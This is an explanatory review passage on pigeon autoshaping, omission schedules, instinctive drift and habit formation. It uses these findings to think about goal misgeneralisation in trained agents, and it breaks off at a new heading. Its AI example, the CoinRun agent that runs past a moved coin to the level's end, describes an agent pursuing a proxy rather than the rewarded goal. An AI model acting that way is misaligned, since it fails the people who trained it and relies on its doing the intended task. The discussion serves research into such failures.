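# Cue-following that survives its own costs as a model of goal misgeneralisation

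## Two kinds of learning, and the question they raise about trained agents

Animals learn which events predict food, and many then approach and touch the thing that predicts it, even when touching it loses them the food. In the best-known case, a hungry pigeon stands in a small chamber with a round key on one wall and a grain feeder below it. From time to time the key lights up for six seconds, and then the feeder opens unless the pigeon has pecked the lit key. The pigeon would eat most by leaving the key alone, but it pecks anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that some of the birds in the original 1969 experiment kept pecking over more than 1,000 such trials.

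In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right end.

In the second failure, which AI researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. The right-hand end of the level was a *proxy*, a feature that coincided with reward in training but may not do so later. The pigeon's lit key is a *cue*, a stimulus that predicts reward. Both learners approach something that has coincided with reward, and miss the reward by doing so. How similar the two failures are depends on how each learner learned, and psychologists have studied the pigeon's kind of learning for much longer.

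### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

Psychologists distinguish two basic kinds of learning experiment, and in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) attribute the difference to contingency. In a Pavlovian procedure, a bell rings and meat follows whatever the dog does, and the dog comes to salivate at the bell. In an instrumental procedure (often called "operant"), the outcome depends on what the animal does. Edward Thorndike, who began the study of instrumental learning, shut young cats in boxes that opened only when the cat worked a latch, and rewarded them with food for getting out. Over repeated trials, the cats became more likely to make the movement that opened the box.

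A *contingency* is a dependence between two events, in which the second is more or less likely when the first has happened. Two events can often occur together without a contingency between them. *An Experimental Analysis of Some Behavior-Environment Interactions in Autoshaping with Pigeons* (Wessells, 1974) describes an experiment by Gamzu and Williams that tested this difference. They gave pigeons food with a probability of 0.03 in every second of the session, whether or not the key was lit. About one light in four coincided with food, but the light didn't help predict food, which was just as likely when the key was dark. The birds did not learn to peck. When Gamzu and Williams removed the food from the dark intervals and left the light–food pairings as frequent as before, birds new to the experiment pecked at high rates. Birds that had begun with the uninformative light mostly pecked very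 little even after 35 sessions with the informative one, so early experience with a cue can affect behaviour long after the contingency has changed.

Wessells also cautions that the Pavlovian–instrumental distinction began as a description of what the experimenter does, and that further evidence is needed to show that two different processes occur in the animal. *Pavlovian learning* means learning that a cue predicts an outcome that arrives whatever the animal does, and *instrumental learning* means learning which actions bring about or prevent an outcome. Most real situations allow both kinds of learning. Lewon and Domjan argue that instrumental training can never exclude Pavlovian learning, because a rat has to see and touch a lever to press it, so the sight and feel of the lever come before the food whenever a press produces food.

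### Autoshaping

Skinner, whose work strongly influenced the field for decades, thought Pavlovian learning mainly concerned glands and internal organs. He classed movements that act on the outside world as instrumental learning. The two he and his associates studied most were the rat's lever press and the pigeon's key peck. Trainers taught the key peck by *shaping*, rewarding movements that were closer and closer to a peck.

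In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit the key and then presented grain, without a trainer and without requiring the pigeon to do anything. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in their two sessions of 80 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds in control groups, which got food before the light or food and light at unrelated times, did not reliably peck. Brown and Jenkins called the effect *autoshaping*.

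Brown and Jenkins's argument rests mainly on the first peck, because no reward for pecking can explain a peck that has never happened before. Later pecks are harder to interpret. Once a bird has pecked and then eaten, reward may have strengthened the peck by accident, and in their usual procedure a peck turned off the light and brought the grain at once. They also ran a version in which pecks did not have this effect. Wasserman (1973), in *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck*, notes that seven of the 12 birds in that version either never pecked or pecked at very low rates. The figure of 68 out of 70 is therefore evidence of how readily pigeons start pecking, but a poor guide to how steadily they continue when pecking earns nothing.

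Wasserman's own pigeons show how much the cue itself matters. He lit the key for eight seconds before each delivery of grain, 60 times a day, in a chamber with no other light. In a week only one of six birds pecked the key, and it did so rarely. When he kept a lamp on throughout the session, the other five began pecking within two days. The birds had noticed the key light in the dark chamber, since some of them bobbed at a corner or pushed their heads into the feeder when it came on. Wasserman's explanation is that in the dark the key lit up the whole box, so the birds saw many signs of food and had no reason to single out the key.

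The form of the peck also points to Pavlovian learning, because a bird that had learned only that pecking the key brings a reward would not need a different peck for each reward. In a 1973 experiment that Wessells describes, Jenkins and Moore found that pigeons made short, forceful, open-beaked jabs at a light that predicted grain, much as they peck grain. At a light that predicted water, they pecked more slowly and made swallowing movements. Some birds that were both hungry and thirsty used both kinds of peck within one session, each at the matching light.

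Even the argument from the first peck has a gap. Wessells (1974) points out in his master's thesis, *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, that the light already controlled the movements of Brown and Jenkins's birds after ten or twenty pairings, while the first peck took 45 pairings on average. (That average is slightly above Lewon and Domjan's typical range, possibly because a few birds started late.) Food followed those early movements too, so reward could have strengthened turning towards the key and stepping up to it, which would make a first peck more likely.

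### Omission and extinction

A stronger test is the *omission schedule*, in which reward follows the cue only if the animal does not respond to the cue. Sheffield devised it in the 1960s for dogs, which got no food on trials when they salivated at the signal. The dogs came to salivate anyway, and Lewon and Domjan mention one, Vicki, that went on salivating through 800 trials. Pigeons trained on this schedule with lit keys show the behaviour described at the start. Psychologists call continued responding to a food cue under an omission schedule *negative automaintenance*. If the schedule is in force from the first trial, grain never follows a peck, so accidental reward cannot explain the pecking.

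In *extinction*, the experimenter still presents the cue or allows the response, but no longer gives any reward. The word also refers to the resulting decline in responding. Peterson and colleagues, for instance, trained rats with a lever that slid into the chamber, lit up, and withdrew 15 seconds later as food arrived. The rats licked and gnawed the lever, although this gained them nothing. When the food stopped coming, they touched the lever less.

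Responding goes unrewarded under both extinction and omission, but the cue stops predicting food only under extinction. Under omission, whenever a pigeon doesn't peck the key, it gets grain straight after the light, and this pairing renews the association that makes it peck.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward. It grew partly out of this psychology, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed many of its core methods, drew on research on both kinds of conditioning. The field's terms describe the pigeon in its chamber fairly well.

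At each moment the *agent* is in a *state* (the key is lit), takes an *action* (peck, or hold back) and receives a *reward*, a single number (1 for grain, 0 for none). Its *policy* is the rule that selects actions in each state, often by giving each action a probability. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on under its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. An action in a given state can also have a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

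Agents learn values from *prediction errors*, the differences between what they expected and what they got. In the simplest rule, which Dayan and colleagues use for the pigeon, the value $v$ of the lit key changes after each trial by a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the error:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r - v)$$

Suppose $v$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.2, and grain ($r = 1$) follows every light. The first error is 1, so $v$ rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.8, so $v$ rises to 0.36. After ten trials $v$ is about 0.89, and learning has nearly stopped because the errors are small. In extinction, the light comes without grain ($r = 0$). One such trial lowers $v$ to about 0.71, and further ones take it towards zero. Under omission, $v$ settles near the proportion of trials on which the bird does not peck, so the key light still has a value of about 0.5 for a pigeon that pecks on half the trials.

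When a task unfolds over many steps, the agent cannot wait until the end to learn. It compares its estimate for one state with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state. *CA-AC-MPC* (2026), a paper on automatic control, gives the standard formula for this *temporal-difference error*, which in a lighter notation reads:

$$\delta = \bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr) - V(s)$$

In this equation, $s$ is the state the agent has just left, $s'$ is the state it has reached, $V$ is the estimated value of a state, $r$ is the reward received on the way, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. If a step leads somewhere better than expected, $\delta$ is positive and the estimate for the earlier state goes up, even if no reward has arrived yet. In this way, value spreads back from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it.

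Many agents have two components. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes an *actor*, which selects actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values and passes the temporal-difference error to the actor. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a negative error makes it less likely to.

Equating the critic with Pavlovian learning and the actor with instrumental learning rests on an assumption that Dayan and colleagues call "convenient, though fictive". An animal's Pavlovian predictions are visible only in responses such as salivating and pecking, and those responses can work against what the animal has learned about its actions. The critic in an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent only evaluates the actor's choices and produces no responses of its own. If such an agent were in the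 pigeon's chamber, kept learning and tried both actions often enough, it would learn to leave the key alone, because holding back earns a reward of 1 and pecking earns 0. Standard reinforcement learning therefore doesn't explain the pigeon's pecking, and Dayan and colleagues had to add an explanation.

The distinction between training and deployment has no close counterpart in the animal laboratory. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy, in response to reward. *Deployment* is the agent's use afterwards, often in situations that differ from those of training and often with the parameters frozen. A frozen agent can run past the coin a thousand times without its policy changing. A pigeon has no frozen phase, so it can learn each time it goes without grain.

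### What the pigeon and the agent would have to share

Dayan and colleagues brought the pigeon's conflict into reinforcement learning to explain animals and people. A model of goal misgeneralisation based on the pigeon would instead use the animal to explain a trained agent. What would have to be true for the pigeon's behaviour to help explain the agent's?

Their histories would have to be alike in the relevant respects, and Lewon and Domjan's point about levers suggests that they partly are. Every successful run in CoinRun ended with the agent at the right-hand end, so that place predicted reward about as reliably as a lit key does in autoshaping. But running right also got the agent the coin during training, whereas pecking never produces food for a pigeon on an omission schedule from its first trial. If reward strengthened running right, instrumental learning could produce the agent's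 mistake without any Pavlovian learning.

The agent would also need some mechanism by which a thing's value draws the agent towards it, even when past results count against approaching. Dayan and colleagues presume that evolution supplied this mechanism in pigeons, since approaching signs of food is usually beneficial. Standard actor-critic agents are not built with one. A large network might acquire something like it in training, but that would need to be demonstrated. Even in animals, the mechanisms of the two kinds of conditioning and the way they interact are still unclear, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, a modelling paper.

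The pigeon's persistence is remarkable because the bird keeps pecking even though it experiences the consequences on trial after trial. A frozen agent can't learn from consequences, so its persistence is unsurprising. The comparable case is an agent that keeps training after the coin has moved, and the interesting quantity is how long it keeps pursuing the old goal.

Even if the mechanisms differ, experimental designs from animal research would still be useful for studying trained agents. An omission schedule can distinguish following a cue from pursuing the reward in any learner that can do either, and a programmer could build one into CoinRun by making the coin vanish whenever the agent touches the right-hand wall.

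## Pecking a light that cancels food: the experiments and the dispute over them

In 1969 Williams and Williams tried Sheffield's omission schedule on pigeons. Brown and Jenkins had just shown that pigeons start to peck a key that lights up before food, and Williams and Williams wanted to know whether the birds would keep pecking if a peck cancelled the food. Their paper, *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon*, reports four experiments. Most of the birds kept pecking, and the result became a standard example of behaviour that persists despite its consequences. Later experimenters found anything from heavier pecking to almost none, and researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since.

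### The four experiments of Williams and Williams

In the first experiment, pecking the lit key immediately turned off the light and ended the trial without grain. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten birds given this schedule from their first trial started to peck, and only one stopped. The remaining birds had first been given grain for pecking, and their pecking fell only slightly when it began to cancel the grain instead.

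A single peck cancels the grain, so a bird loses its reward on every trial in which it pecks. Barry Schwartz, who worked with David Williams, later ran four pigeons on a similar schedule, and the least persistent of them pecked on 47% of trials. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, notes that ten of the 13 birds in the original study pecked less than that. One of the 13, P19, learned to hold back and collected over 90% of its rewards, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*. Most birds in this best-known study therefore ate on more than half of their trials, and the picture of a pigeon that pecks away nearly all its food is wrong for them. They still lost a good deal of grain and got nothing for it.

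The second experiment controlled for two simpler causes of pecking. One is generalisation, the spread of a response from one object to a similar one. Pigeons in these studies first learn to eat from the feeder, so they might extend their pecking from the grain to a bright spot on the same wall. The other is stimulus change, since pigeons might peck at anything that suddenly lights up. Williams and Williams concluded that the birds pecked because the light came before food.

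A later experiment with chicks strengthens the case against generalisation. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so they had never approached or pecked at food or water and had no earlier pecks at grain to generalise from. A key then lit up before each forced delivery, on an omission schedule. The chicks approached the light and made feeding movements at it if it predicted food, and drinking movements if it predicted water. They did neither if the light predicted a beakful of sand, and they mostly ignored a light unrelated to food or water.

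In their third experiment, Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up together with the first. Pecks at the second key had no effect, so the grain still came. The pigeons moved their pecks to this harmless key. Williams and Williams then swapped the roles of the two keys several times, without any signal, and the pigeons again moved their pecks to whichever key was now harmless.

This result is surprising if only the pairing of light and food matters, because both lights came on before the same deliveries of grain and predicted them equally well. The obvious reading is that pigeons learn what a peck at each key leads to. They can use this to decide where to peck, but many can't use it to stop pecking.

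*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* presents a model that allows another reading, however. One of its two learning systems updates a light's value only when the bird directs an action at that light. The cancelling key loses value when the bird pecks it and gets no food, and the harmless key gains value when food follows a peck. Such a learner could move to the harmless key without knowing what its pecks cause. The reversals therefore show that the birds' experience with each key matters, but they don't prove that the birds understood the rule.

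The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit both during and between trials. Pecks at this key were harmless too, but it was a poor substitute for the light that came on just before food, and it did little to draw the birds away from the cancelling key. The difference makes sense if birds peck at what predicts food, because a light that is always on doesn't help to predict when grain will come, any more than the uninformative light in Gamzu and Williams's experiment did. The result also means that the harmless key in the third experiment did more than give the birds another bright object to peck.

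### Whether the light going off rewards the peck

Pecks at the cancelling key immediately turned off the light, which Schwartz saw as a possible flaw in the experiment. On trials without a peck, the light went off exactly when the grain arrived. This pairing could have made the light's going off a *conditioned reinforcer*, an event that becomes rewarding by being paired with food. Each peck would then have earned a small reward, and the persistent pecking would be ordinary instrumental learning.

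This explanation predicts a pattern that Williams and Williams had observed, in which pecking rose and fell over time. Trials without a peck would make the light's going off more rewarding. On trials with a peck, the light's going off would reward the peck, but it would become less rewarding because no food came. Pecking would then fade, food would return, and the cycle would start again. The pattern doesn't favour this explanation over a Pavlovian one, though. If the birds peck because the light predicts food, a run of pecks would also weaken that prediction, and a run of trials without pecks would restore it.

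Schwartz removed the possible reward of the light going off in two ways. For all four of his pigeons, the key stayed lit while the bird ate and went off only when the feeder closed, which should, if anything, have made the light's going off unpleasant. For two of the birds, a peck still turned off the light. For the other two, a peck only cancelled the grain, and the light stayed on for its full six seconds.

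If the pigeons had kept pecking because the light went off, both pairs should have pecked far less than the 1969 birds. The birds whose pecks turned off the light pecked on 50% and 47% of trials. The birds whose pecks left it on, and so changed nothing they could see at the time, pecked on 66% and 65%. Schwartz suggests that keeping the light on during the meal had strengthened the association between light and grain. Four pigeons are too few to show how common such heavy pecking is, but they do show that pigeons can keep it up without this hidden reward.

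### What the pigeons learned about their pecks

A pigeon that pecks under omission may never have learned that pecking cancels the food, or it may have learned this and failed to act on it. The difference matters for any comparison with a trained agent.

Comparing omission with autoshaping can't settle the dispute. Birds on an omission schedule get food after fewer lights, so the light is a weaker predictor of food, and this alone could reduce pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972), Schwartz and Williams controlled for this by giving each pigeon two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecks had no effect, and the experimenters matched the frequency of grain to what the bird was getting on red trials. If a bird pecked on 40% of red trials, it got grain on the other 60%, and also on about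 60% of white trials. Red and white therefore predicted food equally well and differed only in whether a peck cancelled it.

The birds pecked the red key less, but they did not stop. So pigeons do learn something about the consequences of their pecks, which makes it hard to describe the persistent birds as simply ignorant of the schedule. It also means that "insensitive to consequences", a common description of negative automaintenance, is too strong.

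The matched trials don't show how much the pairing with food contributes. Comparing omission with extinction can help, since the light predicts food only under omission. Behaviorist Book Club's *Autoshaping*, a web summary of a 1974 paper by Woodard and colleagues, reports that pigeons pecked most when pecks earned food, less when pecks cancelled food, and least when no food came at all. The drop from the first condition to the second shows that consequences matter. But pecking brings no food under either omission or extinction, so the higher rate under omission shows that something other than the consequences keeps the birds pecking there.

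#### Short and long pecks

One explanation for this mixed result is that the key records two kinds of behaviour as the same response. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, timed how long each peck operated the key. Under omission, most pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. A pigeon's first pecks were also short, whatever the procedure. When reward favoured pecks of one duration over the other, only the number of long pecks changed with reward.

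They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding behaviour and are strengthened directly by the arrival of food, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. On this view, an omission schedule could remove the long pecks and leave the short ones. That would explain why the birds in the red and white experiment pecked less at the red key but did not stop.

The division between short and long pecks is probably not this clean. When Williams and Williams's birds followed the harmless key from one side to the other, their pecks changed with the consequences. If those pecks were mostly short, then experience can change at least where the bird aims short pecks. A stiff or slow key may also fail to register very brief pecks, so two laboratories could count different numbers of pecks from birds that behave alike.

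#### Cancelling food and cancelling shock

Schwartz (1973), in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons*, also tested whether pigeons would peck when a peck prevented a shock. Either food or an electric shock followed the lit key, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The birds didn't peck when the shocks were strong, and they pecked on about half of the trials when the shocks were weak. Schwartz then used one key colour for food and another for shock. The pigeons pecked at the food colour and lost the food, but they didn't peck at the shock colour, so they received the shock.

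They would have done better by doing the opposite on every trial. Schwartz concluded that biological predispositions, rather than consequences, often govern the peck. The food trials support this conclusion better than the shock trials do. A bird that pecks often at the food colour has many chances to learn that pecking cancels food, but a bird that never pecks at the shock colour, perhaps because it is frightened, cannot learn that a peck would prevent the shock. Its failure may be due as much to lack of experience as to any predisposition. Still, the contrast between the two colours fits the idea that whether a bird approaches a cue depends on the cue's meaning, and it would be hard to explain if the birds simply liked to peck lit keys.

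### Experiments in which most pigeons stopped

Some experiments did not find sustained pecking under the omission rule. But a low rate counts against negative automaintenance only if similar birds in the same apparatus would have pecked without that rule. Many pigeons hardly peck even when pecking does not cancel food, as Wasserman noted of some of Brown and Jenkins's birds.

Experiments that begin with birds that already peck avoid this difficulty. Behaviorist Book Club's *Responding under positive and negative response contingencies in pigeons and crows* summarises one by Powell and Kelly (1976). They first let pigeons peck a key presented before grain, and then made pecks cancel the grain. Six of eight pigeons nearly stopped pecking. The decline was slower in birds that had trained longer before the change.

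*Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria and colleagues, 2006) is the most direct challenge to Williams and Williams. Sanabria and colleagues put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule after three different training histories. Some birds had had 14 to 16 sessions of *positive automaintenance*, in which food follows the light whether or not the bird pecks. Others had had 168 to 237 such sessions, and the rest had spent 4 to 10 sessions earning food by pecking. In all three groups, 17 to 27 sessions of omission almost eliminated pecking, leaving an average of 1.3 pecks per minute.

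Sanabria and colleagues also wanted to know where the rate was heading, since an experiment may end before the birds have finished changing. They fitted a model in which the rate moves exponentially from its early level to its late one. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$R(t) = R_\infty + (R_0 - R_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $R_0$ is the rate of pecking when omission begins, $R_\infty$ is the rate at which it will settle, $t$ is the time spent on the schedule and $\tau$ sets how slowly the change happens. A persistent habit and a slow learner look similar early on, but they differ in $R_\infty$. The estimates of the final rate came out close to *operant level*, which is the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training. If that is right, these birds kept little or no special tendency to peck the light.

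The rate of 1.3 pecks per minute can't be compared directly with the earlier results, which are the share of trials with at least one peck. If the rate is per minute of lit key, and each light lasts six seconds as it did in 1969, then each minute contains ten lights, with an average of 0.13 pecks per light. The birds would lose at most 13% of their rewards. An average bird in the 2006 study would then resemble P19, the exception in the original study.

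#### Possible reasons for the conflict

The procedures differ most clearly in what a peck does to the light. In Williams and Williams's experiment, a peck turned the light off and ended the trial. In the experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, the light stayed on for a fixed period, and food came only if the bird had not pecked during that time. When the light's duration is fixed, a bird can peck several times in one trial, so experimenters can measure the rate of pecking as well as whether the bird pecked.

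Schwartz's results suggest that this difference doesn't explain why one group of pigeons persisted and the other stopped. If the light's going off were a hidden reward, birds would peck more when a peck turned it off, but when Schwartz ran both versions, the birds with the fixed light pecked more. He regarded the gap between his two pairs as no larger than the usual variation between pigeons, and his key also stayed lit during the meal, which may have encouraged all four birds to peck. Still, two of his birds pecked on about two thirds of trials with a light that stayed on, so a fixed light can't be enough to make pigeons stop.

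The birds' training doesn't explain the conflict either. Powell and Kelly's result suggests that long training can slow the decline, but Sanabria and colleagues found almost no pecking even after more than 160 sessions of positive automaintenance. Some of the birds that persisted in 1969 had no earlier training, and they should have stopped soonest if training were the explanation. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* raises the further possibility that the groups happened to contain different kinds of bird, some drawn to the light and others to the feeder.

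The dispute is more about how long pecking lasts than how it begins. Every bird in the 2006 study had pecked before omission started, so the study could not show whether a light that predicts food is enough to start a pigeon pecking. There is still good evidence that it is. Ten untrained pigeons began to peck under omission in 1969, Schwartz's four did so in 1972, and the force-fed chicks did something similar without ever having pecked at food.

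How persistently pigeons peck under omission is much less certain. They peck on very few trials in some experiments and on as many as two thirds in others, and no known difference in procedure explains the range. Much of the evidence for the higher levels also comes from Williams and Schwartz, who worked together. The safest description is that an omission schedule weakens pecking in nearly all pigeons, often until little is left, but some birds keep pecking for a thousand trials or more and lose a considerable amount of food. A model of goal misgeneralisation based on the pigeon would have to account for both the birds that stop and those that continue.

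### Rats, raccoons, pigs and chicks

In experiments with rats, the cue is usually a sliding lever like the one Peterson and colleagues used. Under omission, the rat loses the food if it touches or presses the lever. The results are as mixed as those with pigeons. Lewon and Domjan mention work by Atnip in which rats learned to press such a lever even though pressing cancelled the food.

Locurto and colleagues (1976), in *Autoshaping, random control, and omission training in the rat*, found a much weaker effect. They compared rats on an omission schedule with two other groups: rats for which the lever always came before food, and rats for which lever and food came at unrelated times. The rats with reliable pairings touched the lever most consistently. At first the omission rats were slightly more likely to touch it on a given trial than the rats with unrelated lever and food, but the difference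 disappeared with more training. When they switched rats that already touched the lever to omission, the rats stopped touching it about as fast as others did in extinction.

That last finding contradicts Woodard and colleagues' result in pigeons, which responded more under omission than under extinction. Part of the reason may be that the equipment counts lever presses but not approaches, since later video studies found that some rats stopped pressing the lever but kept approaching it.

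#### The Brelands' animals

Some cases come from outside the laboratory and predate the discovery of autoshaping. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows, shop displays and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the failures.

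One was a raccoon that had to put coins in a metal box to get food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up the display.

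Pigs had a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away. At first they carried each coin briskly. After weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that this pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the rooting stronger.

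In another display, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide so that it rolled out to a customer. Most learned this, but about a fifth began dragging the capsules back into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some of these birds pulled in more than half of their capsules and got no food for the ones they pulled in.

The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for this pattern, in which trained behaviour gradually gives way to the species' natural ways of getting food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The theory the Brelands had learned assumed that an animal arrives as a blank slate and that any response can be attached equally well to any stimulus. They concluded that both assumptions were false.

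Autoshaping experiments later suggested how the drift might arise. The coin always came before food, so it was a cue for food as well as a tool for getting it. On this account, a raccoon that washes a coin is behaving like a pigeon that pecks a light as if it were grain. This would explain why the pigs worked well at first, since the coins had to become good predictors of food before they could attract feeding movements. It would also explain why hunger made the drift worse.

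However, the Brelands' evidence is thinner than their stories suggest. They had no comparison groups and picked their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures. In the chickens, the trouble almost always began once the capsules started to roll, so the capsules' movement may have mattered as much as their connection with food. The animals' behaviour also usually just delayed the food. A pig that played with its coins still got its food when it finally deposited them, whereas a pigeon on an omission schedule loses the grain if it pecks. The chickens that kept their capsules come closest to the pigeons' situation.

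#### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, placed hungry young chicks in a narrow alley with a food cup that moved whenever the chick moved. For 20 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If the cup is 50 cm ahead and the chick runs 10 cm towards it, the cup moves 20 cm in the same direction, and the gap grows to 60 cm. If the chick instead walks 10 cm away, the cup follows by 20 cm, and the gap shrinks to 40 cm. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it, so holding back was not enough.

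For 20 control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so the chicks could catch up with it by running further than usual. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the rest the whole visible surroundings moved with it.

The chicks that had to walk away from the cup reached the food on 35% of trials when only the cup moved and on 22% when the surroundings moved too. The control chicks succeeded on 99% and 94%. When Hershberger left the cup in one place, every group reached it on at least 96% of trials, so the failing chicks had been able to walk to food and wanted it, but had rarely walked away from the cup when that was the way to reach it. Half of the chicks in the moving surroundings never reached the cup four times in a row, even from a starting distance of 7.6 cm.

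In the half of the experiment where only the cup moved, the chicks first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape on the wall, which marked the place where they and the cup would meet, and eat there. Then they began to turn towards the cup too early and chased it away. As with the Brelands' pigs, a learned solution gave way to a direct approach to food. Nearly all of these chicks had mastered the longest starting distance at some point, but by the ninth day they were doing worse as a group than the chicks in the moving surroundings.

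Hershberger explained the results with a theory that animals control what they see. A chick chooses something to approach, and its legs then move automatically to make that thing look larger. Normally this brings the chick closer, but in the reversed alley each correction increases the error. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* groups the chicks with the pigeons as possible cases of conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. The results don't show which explanation is right. The chicks also had to do more than a pigeon on an omission schedule, which can collect all its food by doing nothing. A chick that merely stopped chasing the cup would have stayed hungry, so the chicks may have failed because they couldn't resist approaching, because they had trouble finding the reversed route, or both.

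One chick in the moving surroundings, No. 3, did solve the problem, succeeding on all but six of its last 60 trials. It moved sideways along the alley with its neck stretched, looking at the wall above the cup. When the shiny tape came directly in front of it, it stopped, lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup out of reach, it chased the cup away as the others did.

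## Habit, prediction or wanting: what kind of behaviour cue-following is

An animal might keep approaching a cue, even when doing so loses it food, for several reasons. The approach may be a *habit*, a response that past reward has attached to a situation and that no longer depends on its outcome. The animal may not have noticed that approaching cancels the food. It may expect food and be getting ready to eat. Or the cue itself may have become attractive, so that the animal approaches a light or a lever much as it would approach food.

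Omission and extinction tests separate some of these explanations. In another test, *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the reward unwanted by following it with illness or letting the animal eat its fill. The experimenter then presents the cue or lever again but gives no reward, so the animal can't learn during the test that responding now leads to an unwanted outcome. If the animal responds less from the start, it must be using what it knows about the reward's current value.

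| Explanation | Under omission | Under extinction | After outcome devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Continues at first after long practice, but never starts without rewarded practice | Continues at first, then fades | No immediate change |
| Unnoticed rule | As frequent as with an equally good cue that carries no penalty | No special prediction | No special prediction |
| Expectation of food | Continues while food often follows the cue | Fades with the expectation | Falls at once |
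| Attraction to the cue | Continues, perhaps in a less costly form | Fades as the cue loses value | No change if the cue's pull is a stored value; an immediate change if it depends on present need |

Failure to notice that responding cancels food can explain why an animal doesn't stop responding, but not why it starts. The pigeons' behaviour also suggests that they did notice, since they pecked less when a peck cancelled food and moved their pecks to a harmless key when one was available.

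Rats adjust in a similar way. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, gave 40 rats 12 sessions in which a lever slid out for ten seconds before a food pellet. In the next five sessions, half of the rats lost the pellet whenever they pressed the lever (omission), and the other half got no pellets at all (extinction). Presses fell about equally in both groups, but videos showed that the rats behaved differently. The extinction group lost interest in the lever and did other things, such as grooming. Most of the omission group still stayed at the lever at least 80% of the time, but they bit and grabbed it less, and instead sniffed it, looked at it or touched it lightly.

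These rats had evidently learned something about which movements lost them food. But a rat that sniffs the lever without pressing it still gets its pellet, so most of the remaining behaviour didn't lose them any. The pellet may even have accidentally rewarded the sniffing. The pigeons' pecks are better evidence of persistence, because the pigeons did lose grain by pecking.

### Habits left over from rewarded practice

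*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) used both omission and devaluation to detect habits. Mice with their heads held still pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first, every press delivered a drink. Later, a press delivered one only after an unpredictable interval that averaged 30 seconds, a schedule that tends to produce habits. One group spent two days on this schedule and the other spent seven.

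Before the devaluation test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of one flavour. It then had ten minutes with the lever, but pressing earned nothing. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one. Overtrained mice pressed about equally in both cases.

In the omission test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but any press restarted the wait. The briefly trained mice pressed less and collected the drinks. The overtrained mice kept pressing and got fewer drinks, and they still pressed at a high rate the next day in a test without drinks.

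Manusky and colleagues also temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier research had linked to habits. Overtrained mice then behaved like briefly trained ones in both tests. Apparently, long practice had stopped the mice's knowledge about the lever and the drink from controlling their presses, but had not erased it.

The omission test lasted only an hour, so it can't show whether such a habit would last for a thousand trials, as some pigeons' pecking does. Also, a mouse that pressed at least once every 20 seconds would never have received a free drink, so it would have had little chance to discover the new rule.

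Reinforcement learning offers one account of how habits form. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024), an essay on motivation in the brain, gives the example of walking to a shelf for candy. At first, the walk is appealing only because the person is thinking of the candy. After enough repetitions, value has spread back from the candy to the walk, and the person may set off without thinking of candy.

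This account doesn't fit a pigeon that has been on an omission schedule from its first trial, because its pecks have never led to grain and so could not have gained value from it. The bird could still form a habit of *approaching* the key, because grain does follow an approach that stops short of a peck. Habit may also contribute to pecking in birds that earned food that way before the rule changed. Neither possibility explains why untrained birds begin to peck.

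The CoinRun agent, whose running did earn it the coin, resembles the overtrained mouse more than the pigeon in this respect.

### Attraction to the cue

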